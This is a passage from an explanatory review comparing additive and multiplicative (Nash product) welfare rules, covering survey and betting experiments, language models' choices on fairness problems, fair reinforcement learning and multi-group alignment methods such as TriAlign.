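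Participants also favoured the product over the rule that maximises the benefit to the worst-off group. But if every benefit is 1, 51 or 101, the product ranks proposals in the same order as a rule that compares the worst-off groups and breaks ties using the next worst-off. Only the problems with a wider range of benefits can separate these two rules. For example, (20, 20, 20) is better for the worst-off group than (15, 60, 90), but its product is 8,000 compared with 81,000.

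The problems also fixed the zero point by describing every benefit as an improvement on the present. Suppose each group were already saving $50 and the proposals listed total savings. Proposal two would become (51, 151, 151) and proposal three (101, 101, 101), so proposal two would have the larger product. We don't know whether people's answers would change too. The wording may also have mattered, since "best compromise" suggests that everyone should get something. People might answer differently if asked which proposal would do the most good.

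All the outcomes were certain, so the answers don't show whether people are willing to break the independence axiom. An agent that maximises the expected product would choose the same proposals and satisfy every VNM axiom. A test of independence would need lotteries, such as a choice between giving someone a hat and tossing a coin for it. Sznycer and Cosmides (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, argue that people strike consistent balances between conflicting moral values. That consistency wouldn't answer the question either, because someone who always added could be just as consistent as someone who always multiplied.

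Moore and colleagues applied both rules to three existing datasets to see how often they disagree in practice. The rules disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 moral dilemmas from Value Kaleidoscope (about 1.5 percent, though the paper prints 15 percent), 3 of 291 cases in a dataset of moral opinions from different demographic groups, and 89 of 12,600 comparisons based on the Moral Machine survey about self-driving cars. These rates are rough because the researchers first had to convert each dataset into utilities and choose a zero point. In one dilemma where the rules disagreed, Owen wants to send flowers to his friend's girlfriend in the friend's name to patch up the couple's relationship. Under the sum he should not send them, but under the product he should.

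### How much more should the worst-off count?

A British survey suggests that the public's view lies about halfway between the sum and the product. In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) asked a representative sample of 2,068 adults how much it is worth to raise someone's life satisfaction from 9 to 10, on a scale from 0 to 10, if raising someone's from 2 to 3 is worth 100 units. The median answer was 49.

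Someone who adds life satisfaction would answer 100. Someone who multiplies it, with a zero point of 0, would compare the increases in its logarithm:

100 × ln(10/9) / ln(3/2) ≈ 26

Adding square roots gives 51, close to the public's answer. Square roots correspond to r = ½ in the family of power means, where r = 1 gives the sum and r = 0 gives the product. Layard and Oparina estimate r at 0.52. Their estimate was about 0.4 among people who said the questions made complete sense and about 1.1 among those who said they made no sense at all, so the overall figure may understate how much people favour the worst-off.

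Other methods give very different results. Layard and Oparina compare their survey with a study by Cooper and colleagues, who asked 300 British adults to choose between gambles over levels of life satisfaction. If raising someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, those choices imply that raising someone from 8 to 10 is worth between 2 and about 12. Multiplying gives 32, and the answers in Layard and Oparina's survey imply more than 50. Multiplying therefore gives the worst-off more priority than the survey answers do, but less than the gamble choices do. Part of the difference between the studies may be that gambles also measure how people feel about risk.

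### Betting on a biased coin

People don't seem to follow the Kelly rule without being taught it. In 2016, Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey gave 61 finance students and young professionals $25 each and half an hour to bet on a coin that they knew would land heads 60 percent of the time. They could win up to $250. A bettor who followed the Kelly rule, staking 20 percent of their money on every toss, would typically reach that limit after about 115 tosses. Only 21 percent reached it, while 28 percent lost everything.

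About two thirds of the participants bet on tails at some point. That is a mistake for anyone who prefers more money to less, because the same bet on heads is more likely to win. The experiment therefore shows that people bet badly, but not which average they would use if they thought it through.

The study *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* tested Peters's claim that people's caution depends on how their wealth changes. David Meder and colleagues taught a small group of volunteers how different images would change their money. On one day the images added or subtracted fixed sums, and on another they multiplied the total. The volunteers' choices between gambles fitted a roughly linear utility function on the additive day and a roughly logarithmic one on the multiplicative day. The analysis is disputed, but even if it is right, the choices on each day fitted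 an expected-utility function, so they don't count against the independence axiom.

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, tested the axioms themselves. Each subject divided a budget between three securities 50 times. Each security paid out in a different one of three equally likely states of the world. A subject who maximised the geometric expectation of the payout would spend a third of the budget on each security, whatever the prices.

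The researchers calculated how far they would have to shrink each subject's budgets to make the choices fit a theory. If they allowed a reduction of up to 5 percent, 63 percent of the subjects were consistent with maximising some utility function. Only 28 percent were also consistent with preferring better chances to worse ones. A subject violates this preference by buying more of an expensive security than of a cheap one, since swapping the two amounts would give the same chances for less money. Just 16 percent were consistent with expected utility.

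For 85 percent of subjects, departures from these more basic requirements were larger than any further departure from independence. A theory that gives up only independence would therefore leave most of the inconsistency unexplained. The experiment doesn't test the Nash product directly, because subjects had only one thing to value, their own money. With a single component, maximising the Nash product is the same as maximising expected utility.

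### Do language models favour the product?

Moore and colleagues also gave their problems to language models that are now several generations old. Without a description of either rule, GPT-4 chose the proposal with the largest product in 63 of 72 answers where the rules favoured different proposals, and never chose the one with the largest sum. But when both rules favoured the same proposal, it chose that one in only 16 of 40 answers, little better than chance. Claude 3 Opus did much the same, with 67 of 72 and 18 of 40. If the models had been maximising the product, they would have done well on both kinds of problem. They could usually find the largest product when asked to, so the arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle.

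A preference for equality can also look like a preference for a larger product of utilities. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) describes two people who must share three goods. One division gives each person a utility of 35, another gives them 45 and 65, and a third gives them 80 and 40. The first is the most equal, the second is best for the worse-off person, and the third has both the largest sum and the largest product.

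Hosseini and Khanna asked four models for the fairest way to divide goods. The models rarely proposed the most equal division, which people often choose. But when two of them, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had to pick from a list of divisions, they consistently favoured equality. A model's answers to one kind of question may therefore be a poor guide to its answers to another.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026) tests newer models in two-player games and defines both a sum and a Nash product for scoring the results. The two measures largely agree in these games, so the benchmark reports only how often models maximise the sum. One exception is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Suppose each driver gets 3 if both swerve and 1 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 4. The sum is 6 whether one or both swerve, but the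 product of their gains over the lowest payoff is 4 when both swerve and 3 when only one does. Games like this could show which rule a model's choices fit better.

### Why a learning agent needs a memory

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect rewards by trial and error. Most methods rely on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation as the next reward plus the value of the situation that follows. The agent can ignore the rewards it has already collected, because they add the same amount to every option.

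This no longer works if the agent multiplies the totals of several rewards, because the best action then depends on the totals so far. Suppose the agent can give Alice 3 more units or Bob 2 more. If Alice already has 5 and Bob has 1, the products are 8 × 1 = 8 and 5 × 3 = 15, so the agent should help Bob. If Alice has 1 and Bob has 5, the products are 4 × 5 = 20 and 1 × 7 = 7, so it should help Alice.

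*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an agent does much worse without memory. One of ten users, chosen at random, receives 1 unit. The agent then gives 1 unit to every user except one. An agent that remembers who received the first unit can leave that person out, so everyone ends with 1 unit and the geometric mean is 1. An agent without memory has only a one-in-ten chance of leaving out the right person. If it leaves out anyone else, that person ends with nothing and the geometric mean is 0. Its expected geometric mean is 0.1.

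The Nash product gives a different answer because it takes expectations before multiplying. If the agent without a memory leaves someone out at random, each user has a 0.1 chance of the first unit and a 0.9 chance of the second, so each expects 1 unit. The product of these expectations is 1, as high as with a perfect memory, even though someone ends up with nothing nine times out of ten. Fan and colleagues maximise the expected geometric mean instead, because they don't want to call a policy fair if it is fair only on average.

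Their agent needs a memory, but it doesn't have to break any VNM axiom, because it assigns a single number to each complete history and maximises the expected value of that number. The Bellman equation works again if the description of each situation includes everyone's total so far, although the agent then has many more situations to learn about.

An agent that maximises the Nash product doesn't need to keep track of the rewards it has collected. Ties aside, it can switch to a weighted sum once it has found the best policy, as the couple choosing a home could. The calculation in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the same weights for a learning agent, namely 1 divided by each reward's expected total.

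Multiplying before taking expectations also makes the best policy harder to find. Fan and colleagues show that finding it is at least as hard as dividing indivisible items among people to maximise the product of their utilities. If a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, no efficient algorithm can always get arbitrarily close to the best division. Efficient methods do exist for maximising the product of expected rewards, partly because a 50 percent chance of an item counts as half of it, so lotteries make items divisible.

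Fan and colleagues' algorithm keeps a running total for each user and chooses the action that seems likely to lead to the best final totals. It isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, but it did well in two simulations. In one, a taxi could earn separate rewards on several routes. An agent that maximised a weighted sum completed the most trips overall but neglected some routes, even with weights chosen to give it the highest Nash score. The new algorithm had the highest Nash score and came second on total trips.

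In the other simulation, agents collected gold, gems and swords. When the researchers raised the reward for swords to 50, the additive agent switched to swords and neglected gems, while the multiplying agent collected almost the same mixture as before. The multiplying agent's choices aren't completely independent of the units, because the program adds a small constant to each total to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. That constant lowers the zero point by a fixed amount, which matters less when the rewards are larger.

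### Training language models for several groups

Developers usually train language models on people's preferences by adding them. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes the goal of the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as maximising the expected sum of users' utilities. (A rival called Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use the Nash product. As *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) explains, it looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in a game that neither player would gain by changing alone.)

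Some researchers have tried multiplying instead. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), Zhong and colleagues (2024) learned a separate reward for each party and then trained one policy to maximise the Nash product, the sum or the minimum. Moore and colleagues cite a project in which Bakker and colleagues used the same three rules to rank statements meant to build consensus, and found that the choice of rule made little difference.

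*GTAlign* (2025) scores each answer once for the user's welfare and once for the model's, and compares four ways of turning the scores into a reward. Training on a weighted product produced the highest "social welfare", with an average improvement of 7.2 percent. This result depends on how the researchers measure social welfare, since a model trained on a product has an advantage on any measure that rewards balance.

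Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *TriAlign*, used an idea based on the Nash product to fix a more specific problem. Language models that adapt their style to a user's background can also become less accurate for some groups. The researchers simulated users from 75 social groups and trained a small model to give all of them correct answers in a style that suited them. If R is the reward for one group's answers, that group contributes

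R + λ ln(R + ε)

to the training objective, where λ sets the importance of the logarithm and ε is a small constant. The logarithm makes an improvement count for more when a group's reward is low. The researchers trained the model with and without this term and measured its accuracy on a test of social stereotypes (StereoSet) and one of general knowledge (MMLU-Pro).

| Test | Worst group, without the term | Worst group, with it | Average, without the term | Average, with it |
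|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | 61.3% | 77.3% | 70.8% | 78.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 71.3% | 80.0% | 78.6% | 80.5% |

The average rose along with the worst group's accuracy, so improving balance didn't reduce the total. But the groups weren't really competing, because a correct answer for one doesn't prevent a correct answer for another. The benefit was also less consistent elsewhere. When MMLU-Pro questions specified the user's preferred style, the fully trained model's worst group scored 75.7 percent, almost the same as the 75.5 percent from a simpler prompting method.

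TriAlign's objective also differs from the Nash product in that it applies the logarithm to the reward from each run before taking the expectation. A system that maximised it exactly would therefore satisfy the VNM axioms, including independence.

Another approach multiplies the objectives' gains from each training step. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a bargaining method that combines the objectives' gradients, the directions of change that would improve each one fastest. Each objective's weight is roughly 1 divided by the improvement it gets from the step. Suppose two gradients are at right angles and the second is ten times as long, perhaps only because its reward uses smaller units. Adding them would move the model ten times as far in the second direction. The bargaining method gives them weights of 1 and 0.1, so the model moves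 equally far in both.

The zero point here is the model before the step, so it moves every time the model changes. The method therefore solves a new bargaining problem at each step rather than maximising one fixed product throughout training. The bargaining happens during training, and the finished model need not multiply anything when it makes a choice.
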